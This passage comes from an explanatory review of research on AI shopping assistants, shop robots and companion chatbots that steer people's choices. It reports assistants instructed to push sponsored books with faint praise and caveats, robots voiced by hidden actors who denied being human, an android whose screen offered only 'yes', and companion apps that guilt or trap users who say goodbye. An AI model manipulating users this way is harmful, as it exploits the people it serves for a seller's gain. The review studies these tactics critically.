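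The subtle version provides somewhat better evidence because users were randomly assigned to it. Its models cut the gap in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8 and the gap in caveats from 55 to 38, and they sold fewer sponsored books. But they also toned down their personal appeals, so several techniques changed at once. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign some models only to praise the sponsored book and others only to play down its rivals.

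If faint praise does work, it will be difficult to police. A regulator can catch an invented award by checking the record, but can't catch a dull sentence about a good book that way, because the sentence isn't false. The assistant misleads by doing less than it could, like the robot that brought one plate when it could have carried two.

Shoppers report acting on an assistant's warnings. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* describes a survey of 1,035 US adults by Envision Horizons in February 2026. Among those who shop with AI, 50.9% said they had abandoned a purchase after an assistant raised concerns. Many of those warnings may have been deserved, and the survey relied on people's memories. Still, the result suggests that a seller who controlled the warnings would have considerable influence.

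### Did people want the books they chose?

People who used the persuasive assistants kept their books at least as often as people who used the search page. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants had really convinced people. They argue that people who had merely been pressured into a choice would have readily swapped the book for cash.

But in every version, more than 60% of people swapped a book they had chosen, worth $7.40 on average, for one dollar. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. Most participants evidently cared little about the book, so they had little reason to resist a recommendation. They also received the same $2 fee however carefully they chose, and the session took about 11 minutes, so accepting the assistant's favourite was a sensible way to finish.

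The result does rule out that steering regularly left people with books they disliked, since they should then have kept fewer of them. The rate at which people kept their books was 4.6 points higher with the persuasion version than with the search page, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. But the assistant always picked its five books from the closest matches to the reader's request, so someone it steered usually got one suitable book instead of another. People would therefore have kept their books at similar rates whether the assistant had convinced them or they hardly cared which of the five they got.

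After learning in the debriefing which books had been sponsored, 26 people who had used the persuasion version gave up a book they had first decided to keep. That is about one in six of those who had first kept theirs, compared with about one in 13 on the search page. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had no reason to feel misled, so the share may have been higher among those who had chosen a sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues attribute the change to reactance, although a few people may have been trying to give the answer the researchers seemed to want.

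People who had seen labels changed their minds at a similar rate, even though they already knew which books were sponsored. The debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, and that may have bothered them more than the sponsorship did.

People liked talking to an assistant whether or not it was promoting sponsored products, so customer satisfaction ratings would not have exposed the steering. They rated their experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the placement and persuasion versions, and 3.85 with the search page.

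### Would it work for other purchases?

The experiments covered one inexpensive product and a single session of typed chat. Someone buying a washing machine has more to lose and would probably take longer to decide. Salvi and colleagues also asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed an obvious defence. Morine's *Will Shoppers Ever Stop Second-Guessing AI Brand Recommendations?* reports a survey by the public relations firm Idea Grove in which 98% of consumers said they would check an unfamiliar brand that AI had recommended. People may check less often than they say, but even an occasional look at independent reviews would weaken the effect of a slanted description.

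Because of logistical problems, Salvi and colleagues paid participants the price of the e-book instead of sending it. The problems were discovered only after the data had been collected, so they could not have influenced anyone's choice.

Steering could also be stronger in practice than in the experiments. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would promote each product to the people most likely to want it. Regular use of an assistant might strengthen or weaken the effect.

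Steering also worked in an earlier experiment with only two products, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used GPT-4 as a shopping assistant for a hypothetical purchase and instructed it to ask about people's preferences and subtly steer them towards one of the products without lying. They estimated that about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product.

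That figure is close to the 34-point gap between the persuasion and placement versions of the book assistant, but Werner and colleagues measured the difference between pushing people towards one product and pushing them towards the other. If both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18 people in 100 away from what they would have chosen without steering. By that measure, the book assistants had roughly twice the effect, though the models, products and stakes all differed.

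In the GPT-4 experiment, 61% of people noticed the steering, far more than in the book experiments. Favouritism is easier to spot between two products than among dozens. Asking people whether the assistant had been trying to influence their choice may also have made them suspicious. The steering still had a significant effect on those who noticed it, which is consistent with the book experiments, where the labels had only a weak effect on buyers.

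Neither experiment shows that an assistant can sell people something unsuitable. In *ConvApparel* (2026), people shopped for clothes with either a good recommendation system or a deliberately bad one. With the bad system, fewer people found an item they would consider buying, and conversations ended slightly sooner. The bad system was not instructed to persuade, so the study does not measure how far sales talk could make up for a poor match. But it suggests that an assistant has to stay fairly close to what the customer asked for. If so, a sponsor would find it easier to get its product chosen over similar ones than to create demand for a bad one.

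### What a rejection rate can show

Other evidence suggests that shoppers may be hard to steer. Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reported that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest.

Customers can reject most suggestions and still be easy to steer. Everyone who used the book assistant saw at least five books and could choose only one, so they turned down at least 80% of what it showed them. Yet most people who used the persuasion version chose a sponsored book. A rejection rate depends heavily on how many products the assistant shows. To measure steering, researchers have to compare how often people choose the same product when the assistant promotes it and when it doesn't.

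Many shoppers say they abandon an assistant when its suggestions are poor. In a survey of 2,000 UK and US consumers for the retail software company Nosto, 69% of those who had received irrelevant suggestions said they had given up on an AI assistant and searched elsewhere, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Many online shoppers using AI assistants but some have walked away*. A shop that pushes badly matched products may therefore lose the sale.

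### Assistants already in use

Researchers outside the companies can see what a commercial assistant recommends, but they usually can't see its instructions or switch its promotions on and off. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) studied the recommendations in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They used 117 questions that real users had asked about physical products, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries above search results) each question three times.

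An audit of product recommendations found that ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called some product the best in 73% of its answers, compared with 43% and 48% for the other two. Companies can evidently choose whether their systems sound like a friend with an opinion or a buying guide. The audit did not measure whether the personal wording made anyone more likely to buy.

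The study also did not show that advertisers influenced the answers. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, which makes hidden favouritism difficult to detect from a single answer. OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research that found advertisements were most likely to appear when users asked for product recommendations, in 10 to 14% of sessions. An advertisement next to an answer differs from the book experiments, where the model's own description served the sponsor.

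Recommendations seem to lead some people to look up a brand. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people whose assistant had recommended a brand they had shown no recent interest in. Compared with matched periods before the recommendation, Google searches for the brand rose by 4.3 percentage points, visits to its website by 2.4 points and visits to its pages at retailers by 1.0 point. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers. They could not see whether people bought anything, and a person who asks an assistant about running shoes may already have been planning to look at several brands.

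The figures are much smaller than those from the book experiments, but they measure something different. Everyone in those experiments had to choose a book, whereas most people who hear of a new brand on an ordinary day don't need to buy anything.

Sales records from online shops also suggest a modest effect. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) compared visitors who arrived from ChatGPT with those from other sources. A 2025 draft of the study covered 973 shops over 12 months, according to a summary by Erlin. Visitors who came through affiliate links, which earn the referring website a commission, were 86% more likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT. Those from ordinary search results were about 13% more likely. Kaiser and Schulze also cite an industry report that found the opposite: 15.9% of visitors from ChatGPT made a purchase, compared with 1.8% of visitors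 from search.

Neither comparison measures how persuasive ChatGPT is. Someone who clicks an affiliate link may have already read a review and settled on the product, while someone who clicks through from a chatbot may still be looking around. Surveys have a similar weakness. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* reported that half of the AI shoppers in the Envision Horizons survey said they had at least sometimes switched from their usual brand on an AI's recommendation. Shoppers would have given the same answer if an honest assistant had found them a better product.

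A platform could measure how far its assistant changes what people buy by randomly turning the assistant's promotion of sponsored products on and off, then comparing purchases, returns and later complaints. Companies routinely run such tests on their own websites, but have little reason to publish results showing that customers bought worse products.

### Accurate advice that leaves a buyer worse off

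An assistant can harm some customers even when it favours no seller. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows this with an economic model of three products, one each of high, middle and low quality. The shopping platform sells two of them, and an outside shop sells the third. Without AI, customers compare only the platform's two products. The AI assistant can search all three, has exact information about how much each customer values quality, and recommends the two products that would benefit that customer most.

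Guo and colleagues assume that when customers compare two products, they give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. Which one stands out depends on the products being compared. One simple way to identify it is to compare ratios. If a laptop is worth three times as much as the alternative but costs only twice as much, its quality stands out. If it costs four times as much, its price does.

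Suppose a customer values three laptops at $1,000, $700 and $300. These numbers are invented, but they follow the model's logic. Without AI, the platform offers the best laptop for $600 and the cheapest for $200. The best is worth 3.3 times as much to the customer as the cheapest but costs only three times as much, so its quality stands out. The customer buys it and gains $400, the difference between its value and its price.

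The assistant then brings in the middle laptop from the outside shop at $350, and the new competition lowers the other two prices.

| Laptop | Value to the customer | Price with the assistant | True gain | Gain as the customer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $1,000 | $550 | $450 | $50 |
| Middle | $700 | $350 | $350 | $70 |
| Cheapest | $300 | $150 | $150 | Not recommended |

The assistant correctly recommends the best and middle laptops. But the best one is now worth only 1.43 times as much as the middle one and costs 1.57 times as much, so its price stands out. If the customer therefore counts each dollar of quality as only 60 cents, as in the last column, the middle laptop looks like the better deal. The customer buys it and gains $350, which is $50 less than before the assistant existed, even though the best laptop has become cheaper and is still on the list.

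Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. It affects only some customers, and in the market where it arises, customers as a group still gain from the assistant. The result depends on the model's assumption about attention, and the model provides no estimate of how many real shoppers would make the mistake. It does show that customers can buy badly even when an assistant ranks products correctly, because their choices also depend on which alternatives it shows them. A seller could exploit this by adding a product that makes a rival look expensive.

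An assistant can also make the high- and middle-quality products more expensive when the platform sells both. The seller of the middle product has to charge everyone the same price, so to win customers who care little about quality, it would have to cut the price for customers who would have paid more. It may prefer to keep the price high and give up the less profitable group.

Letting an AI agent pick the product removes the faulty comparison, because the agent gives price and quality their proper weight. The customer still approves the purchase but no longer compares products. In the model, the agent always serves the customer, but the book experiments give good reason to doubt that assumption when a sponsor writes the instructions. Even an agent that serves the customer can push prices up, because it gives higher quality its full weight, which lets the makers of better products charge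 more.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) makes a related argument using a simulated market in which a language model chooses between two sellers' contracts on a customer's behalf. A model that makes fewer mistakes does not necessarily leave the customer better off, because the outcome also depends on the sellers' incentives. The paper therefore recommends that evaluations of AI buyers report those incentives and the customer's losses alongside accuracy.

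## Do robots in shops sell more?

Researchers have put robots in working shops in several countries and recorded what customers did with their own money. These customers wanted bread or a shirt, whereas many people in the book experiments seemed to care little about the book. But a shop can't easily show a robot to one customer and hide it from the next, so researchers compare different days, hours or shops, which may differ in many other ways. In several trials, a hidden person also spoke through the robot.

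### Many stop, few buy

Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *From Metrics to Meaning*, ran a 12-day test of a robot at a Japanese shop that sells mattresses and pillows. The robot, Sota, is 28 cm tall and looks like a child. It stood at the entrance near a sample pillow, and OpenAI's GPT-4 models generated what it said. The robot was absent for four days, present for four, and present on a white display stand for four. The researchers alternated these arrangements to balance weekdays and weekends, and used video to track about 62,000 passing groups. The counts below were calculated from the percentages they reported.

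| | No robot | Robot | Robot on a stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups passing | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Groups that stopped | 147 | 328 | 497 |
| Stopped: children only | 4 | 95 | 200 |
| Stopped: adults only | 112 | 81 | 89 |
| Stopped: children with adults | 30 | 146 | 208 |
| Entered right after a clerk approached | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Purchases | 17 | 18 | 13 |

The share of groups that stopped rose from 0.73% without the robot to 1.50% with it and 2.48% with the stand. Purchases did not rise, at 0.084%, 0.082% and 0.065% of passing groups respectively. But the trial recorded only 48 purchases, so it could have missed a large effect. The figures are compatible with the robot on its own halving purchases or nearly doubling them. They also cover only buyers who had first stopped outside, so they do not measure the shop's total sales.

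Interviews with six staff suggest why the extra attention was worth so little. Groups of children on their own made up 2.7% of those who stopped when there was no robot, 29% with the robot and 40% with the stand. The number of adults who stopped without children fell. One clerk said "children don't buy beds", and the manager said the goods cost 400,000 to 500,000 yen. Many more parents stopped too, but clerks thought most had no plan to shop. Some visitors chatted with the robot, touched the pillow and left satisfied.

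The robot also got in the way of the human sales staff. Clerks did not like to interrupt a conversation, and the robot's pauses before replying made it hard to tell when one had ended. Of the groups that stopped, clerks approached 20% when there was no robot, 13% when there was one and 5% when it had a stand. The share fell partly because more groups stopped. The clerks approached 29, 44 and 24 groups respectively, so missed approaches can't fully explain the flat sales.

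### A voice actor in a bakery

An earlier trial at a small bakery in Osaka had a more encouraging result for shopkeepers. In July 2021, Song, Baba and colleagues put one Sota robot at the entrance and another inside, where it recommended six of the shop's more than 50 types of bread (*Service Robots in a Bakery Shop*, 2022). The robots worked from Thursday to Sunday in two consecutive weeks, and the researchers hid them on the three days in between.

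On days with robots, sales were 39% higher than in the same period of the previous year, compared with 13% higher on days without them. The number of customers rose by about 16% in both cases, so the difference came from spending per customer, which rose 18% on robot days and fell 3% on the other days.

The comparison is weak because only three days were without robots, all from Monday to Wednesday. The pandemic had also disrupted shopping in 2020, the previous year used for comparison. But the gap was similar when sales were compared with those two weeks before the trial. They were up 19% on robot days and down 1% on days without robots. The unsold bread also suggests that the recommendations worked. On average, 3.0 of the recommended breads were left at closing time on robot days and 7.6 on days without robots, while leftovers of other breads hardly changed.

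It is less clear whether the robot itself increased sales. A professional voice actor spoke through the robot inside the shop, and a student from a drama club spoke through the one at the door. Software made their voices sound childlike, and the researchers told them not to admit to being human. This arrangement, known as a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, shows what a skilled performer can sell while customers believe they are dealing with a machine. The voice actor never recommended bread in person during the trial, so it can't show how much the robot's body added to sales, if anything.

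The researchers also used video of 380 customers to find which sales talk worked best. The robot inside sometimes described a bread and sometimes told customers to look at one and put it on their tray. Each additional second of these instructions was associated with 83% higher odds that the customer would buy a recommended bread. The researchers advised shops to have robots "command" customers in this way. But the operator could see the customers and may have talked longer to those who already looked interested, so their interest could explain why they heard more instructions and bought the bread.

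The robot at the bakery door did no better than the one at the bedding shop. About 3% of 12,461 passers-by stopped, and most of those who spoke to it talked about something other than the bakery. Some customers began to call the bakery "a store with robots", so the robot may have made it more memorable.

### When staff vouch for the robot

Customers often ignore shop robots, and they may pay more attention if the staff seem to take the robot seriously. *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks* (Okafuji, Song and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two bakeries over 15 days. Each had a Sota that recommended five breads, and voice actors again spoke through it and denied that they were human. In one bakery, the clerks mostly left the robot alone. In the other, they thanked it for announcing customers, chatted with it and repeated its advice. If it recommended the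 salt bread, a clerk would call out that the shop recommended it too.

The researchers compared sales while the robot was working with sales while it was off. At the bakery where clerks endorsed the robot, the recommended breads made up 8.6% of all bread sold while it was working and 7.1% while it was off. At the other bakery, their share was 14.5% with the robot working and 15.5% with it off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain at the first bakery was about 70 extra recommended breads over the trial, or roughly five a day.

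Customers in the bakery with endorsement also rated the robot as more trustworthy and influential. However, the clerks there were recommending the bread too, and the trial did not test their recommendations without a robot. Those recommendations alone might have sold the extra five a day. The robots worked only from late morning to late afternoon, with a break, and tastes in bread may differ at breakfast or in the evening. Okafuji and colleagues had no earlier hourly sales figures to correct for this.

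The robot's effect grew over the two weeks, whereas it should have faded if customers were buying because the robot was new to them. In the bakery with endorsement, the recommended breads' share of sales was 7.5% higher with the robot working than with it off during the first eight days, and 42% higher during the last seven. The share of customers who interacted with the robot there rose from 31% in the first two days to 47% in the last two. Differences between morning and afternoon tastes should have been much the same in both weeks, so they do not easily explain the growth. But two weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off, since someone who shops once a week would have met the robot only two or three times.

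### Six months with the same customers

The longest of these trials ran for six months at the same Osaka bakery as the 2021 trial. In *New Comer in the Bakery Store*, Song, Baba and colleagues (2024) placed a Sota there every Friday and Saturday, with a voice actor speaking through it. They asked 378 departing customers how often they visited, how often they had encountered the robot and whether they had bought a bread it recommended.

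Among weekly customers, 8.3% of those meeting the robot for the first time said they had bought a recommended bread, compared with 33.3% of those who had met it two or three times and 47.8% of those who had met it more often. Among less frequent customers, the share stayed between 25% and 27%, however often they had met the robot. Song and colleagues think that weekly customers arrive with fixed habits and that the robot gradually changed those habits as customers got to know it.

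Novelty doesn't explain this pattern well, because the customers most used to the robot bought the most. But the researchers questioned each customer only once, so the pattern comes from comparing different people. Regulars who liked the robot may have kept coming on Fridays and Saturdays, while those it annoyed switched to other days. The trial also had no period without a robot, so it can't rule out that some of these customers discovered the breads for themselves.

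If the robot changed their habits, it may have done so in an ordinary way. A regular who tries the salt bread because of the robot and likes it has a good reason to buy it again. The recommended breads cost about 250 to 350 yen, so customers risked little by trying one. The operator could also mention earlier visits, for example by pointing out that a bread was different from the customer's last choice. That is useful to someone who wants variety, and it may also make a customer feel known.

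### Selling to parents through their children

The children who crowded around the robot in the bedding shop didn't help it sell bedding, but one clerk thought the robot would be perfect for selling toys. In the bakery, children did influence some purchases, according to the three workers interviewed after the six-month trial. They said parents often left their children talking to the robot while they shopped. When the robot told a child that a certain bread was brilliant, the child would sometimes ask a parent to buy it, then return to tell the robot that they had bought it. One worker said the robot's power of recommendation "seemed quite strong for the children".

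Parents benefited too. Workers said parents shopped longer and examined the bread more carefully when the robot kept their child busy. But the child was taking advice from a robot friend with instructions to promote six products, and had no way of knowing that an adult was speaking through it.

The sales data do not show how strong this influence is. In the 2021 trial, children appeared more likely than adults to take the recommended breads, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Song and colleagues nevertheless suggested that shops target children, with or without their parents, adding only that ethical issues would need attention. Robots can also attract children when a shop is not targeting them. A small robot with a child's voice drew them to a shop selling expensive beds, although the manager did not want them there.

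### The android that sold clothes

Papers on shop robots often cite Geminoid F, a female android (a robot built to look like a real person) that sold cashmere sweaters at a department store in Osaka. Okafuji and colleagues write that it sold about twice as much as an average human salesperson. But the account in *Geminoid Studies* (2018), a book edited by Ishiguro and Dalla Libera, compares only the number of customers served, roughly 40 a day for the android and 15 for a human clerk. The android sold 43 sweaters over ten days. *Minami-chan* (2016) puts the total at about $4,300.

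In a later trial, reported in *A touch display dialog system with an android in sales situation* (Watanabe, Ogawa and Ishiguro, 2016), an android sold 34 men's shirts in 13 days, for 610,000 yen. That ranked it sixth against the 24 saleswomen on the same floor, although it could not move around and had about a tenth as many products to sell. But the researchers did not test a human clerk at the same counter with the same shirts, and they say they cannot tell whether customers were responding to the android, the conversation or the shirts.

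The android followed a prepared script. It spoke aloud, and the customer answered by tapping a reply on a touch screen, which a recorded voice then read out. Watanabe and colleagues designed the replies to lead the customer towards a purchase:

- When the android wanted information, such as the customer's build, the screen offered replies with different meanings.
- To create a bond, the screen sometimes answered without waiting for a tap. If the android remarked that the customer looked happy, the recorded voice might reply that the customer was enjoying the conversation.
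- When the android asked whether the customer liked a shirt, the screen offered only one answer, which was yes.
- For the decision to buy, it offered several replies that all meant the same thing. The researchers thought a single button would not make customers feel that they had decided for themselves.

This is the clearest attempt at steering in any of these trials. Customers could still leave, and at least 261 of the 295 bought nothing. The trial had no version with honest choices for comparison, so we can't tell whether the rigged replies led anyone to buy a shirt.

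In the sweater trial, the android also guessed at personal details, as a fortune-teller would, and paid exaggerated compliments. One customer said that such praise from a human clerk shows a strong wish to sell, but that the android gave this impression less strongly. A clerk at the bedding shop also thought that a robot could say things the staff would not. If many customers react as the sweater customer did, a robot could use flattery that would make them wary coming from a person.

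Novelty may explain the sweater sales. The researchers doubted this because 76% of customers already knew about the android from earlier trials at the store, but customers could have known about it without having talked to it. Customers do not normally come to a store to see a saleswoman, but 32% of the 242 interviewed had come to the sales floor to see the android, and only 14% had come to look for a sweater.

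### Paying to meet the robot

A robot's value as an attraction depends on where it stands. *From stopping to shopping* (Brengman, De Gauquier and colleagues, 2021) compared Pepper with a tablet kiosk outside a chocolate shop at an airport. Passers-by touched Pepper's screen 26 times as often as the kiosk's. More people entered the shop on Pepper's days, and the shop recorded more transactions and took more money, though it may have been busier on those days anyway. Fading novelty is less of a problem for a seller at an airport, because many travellers pass the shop only once. A robot there can be new to most of its audience for years.

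A robot that draws shoppers' attention doesn't necessarily bring them into the shop. De Gauquier, Brengman and colleagues (2021), in *A field observational study on the placement of entertaining robots in retailing*, filmed a Belgian chocolate shop for 42 hours with a robot outside, inside or absent. According to a review by Eriksson, Kuvaja Adolfsson and colleagues, *Customer-Facing Social Robots in the Grocery Store*, a robot outside made more people notice the shop, while one inside was better at getting them to enter. In a later study by De Gauquier's group, a robot drew more attention than a human employee, but the employee brought more people in. Tonkin, Vitale and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Like to Sample?*, compared a robot and a human handing out free chocolate. The robot gave out 46 samples to the human's 30 when both recited fixed lines, but 31 to the human's 50 when both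 actively approached shoppers.

Sometimes the robot is part of the brand being sold. Matsumura and Shiomi (2022), in *An Animation Character Robot That Increases Sales*, built a large robot modelled on Tachikoma, a character from the Japanese series *Ghost in the Shell*, and installed it in a shop run by the studio behind the series. A human operator handled speech recognition and chose many of the robot's replies. Sales of the series' merchandise averaged 86,450 yen a day over two weeks of the winter holidays, compared with 40,025 yen a day over two weeks of the summer holidays.

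Winter and summer may differ in many ways, including which new products were on sale. More importantly, customers who reserved merchandise through a phone app received a time slot in which the robot handed it over and talked with them. Most were already fans, and they may have bought a souvenir to meet Tachikoma, without any persuasion from the robot.

Robots have been less successful commercially than in trials. *Analyzing the Shopping Journey* (2026) notes that Pepper had limited success and that its maker, SoftBank, moved towards Whiz, a robot for jobs such as cleaning. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of getting robots to deal with customers on their own. In the bakery trials, a voice actor ran the robot, which solved that problem, but a shop that has to pay an actor doesn't save the cost of a clerk. Language models could replace the actor, but among these trials only the one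 at the bedding shop used them, and it found no increase in purchases.

### What a rise in sales can mean

A field trial can show that a robot changes what customers do if the researchers randomly choose which days the robot works and run the trial for long enough. To isolate the effect of the robot's body, they would also have to use the same words with and without the body. None of the trials described here did all of this. Most of the Japanese trials come from one network of researchers around Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, and four of them used the same small robot.

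Even a well-established rise in sales would not show how the robot caused it. During the six-month bakery trial, the robot explained which breads were included in the evening discount. Staff said that fewer customers then brought the wrong bread to the till, where hygiene rules meant they had to buy it at full price. Sales figures would count a purchase as a success whether the customer bought an extra loaf with better information after that explanation, or bought a shirt after tapping the only answer on a screen and may have been responding to pressure.

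To tell such cases apart, researchers could put the robot's information on a sign. If the sign sold as much bread as the robot did, the information would probably account for the sales. If the robot sold more, the researchers could check whether customers bought the bread again on days without the robot and whether, as in the book experiments, they changed their minds after a debriefing.

A robot can manipulate customers even if total sales stay flat, by moving them from a product they would have preferred to one with a higher profit margin. It can also drive people away without affecting the average bill of those who remain. In a week-long trial at a Helsinki grocery store, Eriksson and colleagues asked customers whether they found the two robots unpleasant, and four of the 17 who answered said yes. The trial did not measure sales.

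## What happens when an agent keeps pressing?

In most of the shop trials, a customer who lost interest could walk away. Human sellers usually allow this, partly because asking again and again is tiring and embarrassing, but software doesn't get tired or embarrassed. Fogg, who helped run the early experiments on reciprocity and flattery, lists persistence first among six advantages that computers have over human persuaders in *Persuasive Technology*, and later includes it among the ethical concerns. *Artificial Influence* (2023) makes a similar argument about AI, which it says has "unlimited social stamina".

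Persistence might matter even when each attempt is weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that a customer has a 2% chance of agreeing each time an agent offers an extended warranty. A human seller who gives up after three attempts succeeds about 6% of the time. A program that asks 50 times over a year succeeds about 64% of the time.

This calculation assumes that each request has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier refusals. If 2% of customers want the warranty and the rest never will, the first request gets every sale and the other 49 only annoy people. Annoyance could even make later requests less effective than the first. Fogg described a similar limit to the website Affective Design, saying that if designers push too hard with social cues, the experience "eventually breaks or feels artificial". He was commenting on the technology of the time, and an LLM can at least vary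 the wording of its requests.

An agent can press people by repeating a request, by winning a small favour before asking for a larger one, by making it awkward to leave, or by starting conversations the user did not ask for. The evidence is best for making it awkward to leave. None of the experiments described here varied how many times an agent repeated the same request.

### A small request before a larger one

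People who have agreed to a small request are often more willing to agree to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and a common explanation is that people want to act consistently. A randomised online experiment published in 2021 tested this technique with a customer-service chatbot. Users were more likely to give feedback on the chatbot's service if it had used the technique. They were also more likely to give feedback if it wrote in a human-like way, apparently because this increased their sense of social presence.

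Giving feedback takes a little time but no money, so the experiment doesn't show that the technique gets people to buy anything. But the technique would suit a shopping assistant, which could ask a customer to name a favourite coffee, then to save it to a list, and later to let the assistant reorder it every month. The assistant never has to repeat a request that the customer has refused, so it may not seem pushy. Each step may also be useful to the customer. A shop could find out how much the sequence matters by offering some customers the monthly order straight away and comparing acceptance rates.

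### Companions that object to a goodbye

Companion apps earn more when users stay, and users often say when they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 common ways of saying goodbye. These goodbyes appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, in 12% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 12% of those from an earlier study in which people talked daily with a GPT-4 companion for a week.

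Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. De Freitas and colleagues think more engaged users are more likely to say goodbye. But a search for goodbye words is also more likely to find a match in a long conversation, and some conversations may have become long because the chatbot kept talking after the user tried to leave.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps to see how they responded. The users in this audit were not real people. GPT-4o wrote their messages, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye from a fixed list. They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

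- protesting that the user is leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user will miss by going
- suggesting that the companion will suffer if the user leaves
- pressing the user to answer a question
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye
- describing the user as physically unable to leave, for example because the companion has grabbed their arm

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Together, that is 374 of 1,000 replies, or 37%. None of Flourish's 200 replies used any of the tactics, and including them lowers the overall rate to 31%.

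The audit measured only what the apps wrote, so its use of simulated users is less of a problem than it would be in a study of how people react. But the apps had exchanged just a few messages with each simulated user, and they might reply differently to someone they had talked with for months. The researchers also decided which replies were manipulative. About a third of those replies included protests about leaving too soon, though a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" at the end of an evening.

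The audit can't show that the companies planned these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create many of the characters on Character.ai. A character written as a possessive boyfriend will probably object when someone leaves, whatever the company intended. A company might also have trained its model to keep conversations going without intending it to plead. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave, but one app isn't enough to establish that its focus on wellbeing is the reason.

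### What the pleas achieved

To measure the effect on real people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4. A pop-up then told participants that their time was up and asked them to choose a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

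The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, described below, in which people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
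| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That figure is for messages sent after Jessie claimed to have one more thing to say, and it is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost none. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds, making a 15-minute conversation roughly 9% longer.

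An app would gain less than that on average, because most conversations contain no goodbye. If 12 to 23% do, and if the 82-second gain held for real users, the most effective tactic would add about 10 to 19 seconds to the average conversation. A company with millions of users might still want those seconds. The experiment did not test whether the tactics bring people back the next day or stop them from cancelling a subscription. Either effect would matter more to the company, and probably to the user.

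The size of the effect also depends on the setting. Participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, and many may have had nothing urgent to do next. Someone with a bus to catch would be harder to keep. The comparison also favoured the "one more thing" reply, because people had to answer it to learn what the thing was, whereas the neutral farewell closed the conversation. An innocent question about their weekend might have kept some people talking too.

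### Why people stayed

People stayed partly because they were curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who heard that Jessie had one more thing to say rated their enjoyment about the same as those who got a neutral farewell. But their curiosity was much higher, at about 68 on a 100-point scale compared with 51. In the first experiment, curiosity also helped to explain why this reply kept people in the chat.

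Anger seemed to play a part with all five tactics. It was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, as one would expect if people were briefly telling the chatbot off. Guilt explained none of the effects, although some replies seemed designed to cause it. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effects, because participants rated their feelings only after the conversation. Someone who had just spent two minutes asking questions might have inferred from this that they had been curious.

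The conversations support much of this account. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of them, all from people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. Everyone in the "one more thing" group showed curiosity. When Jessie grabbed the user's arm, about a third reacted badly, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" Overall, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, so many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave.

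About 43% also replied politely. One person kept reassuring Jessie after it wrote that it feared being alone again. Another offered to come back after eight in the evening after being told that they could not leave. Nass's group had claimed to find this kind of courtesy in the 1990s, but Heyselaar did not find it in 2022. Heyselaar's result and this one can both be right, because Heyselaar's tutor only asked for a rating, while Jessie acted hurt. But the study had no comparison group who talked to a human, so it is hard to know how much of the politeness was concern for Jessie and how much was habit when typing goodbye.

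In the second experiment, people talked with Jessie for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the "one more thing" reply was equally effective after both. Closeness to the companion might still make some of these tactics work better, since ten extra minutes is too little time to form a relationship, and a reply that relies on curiosity doesn't need one. A plea such as "I need you" might be much more effective after a year of daily conversations, but the experiment did not test that.

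### The backlash

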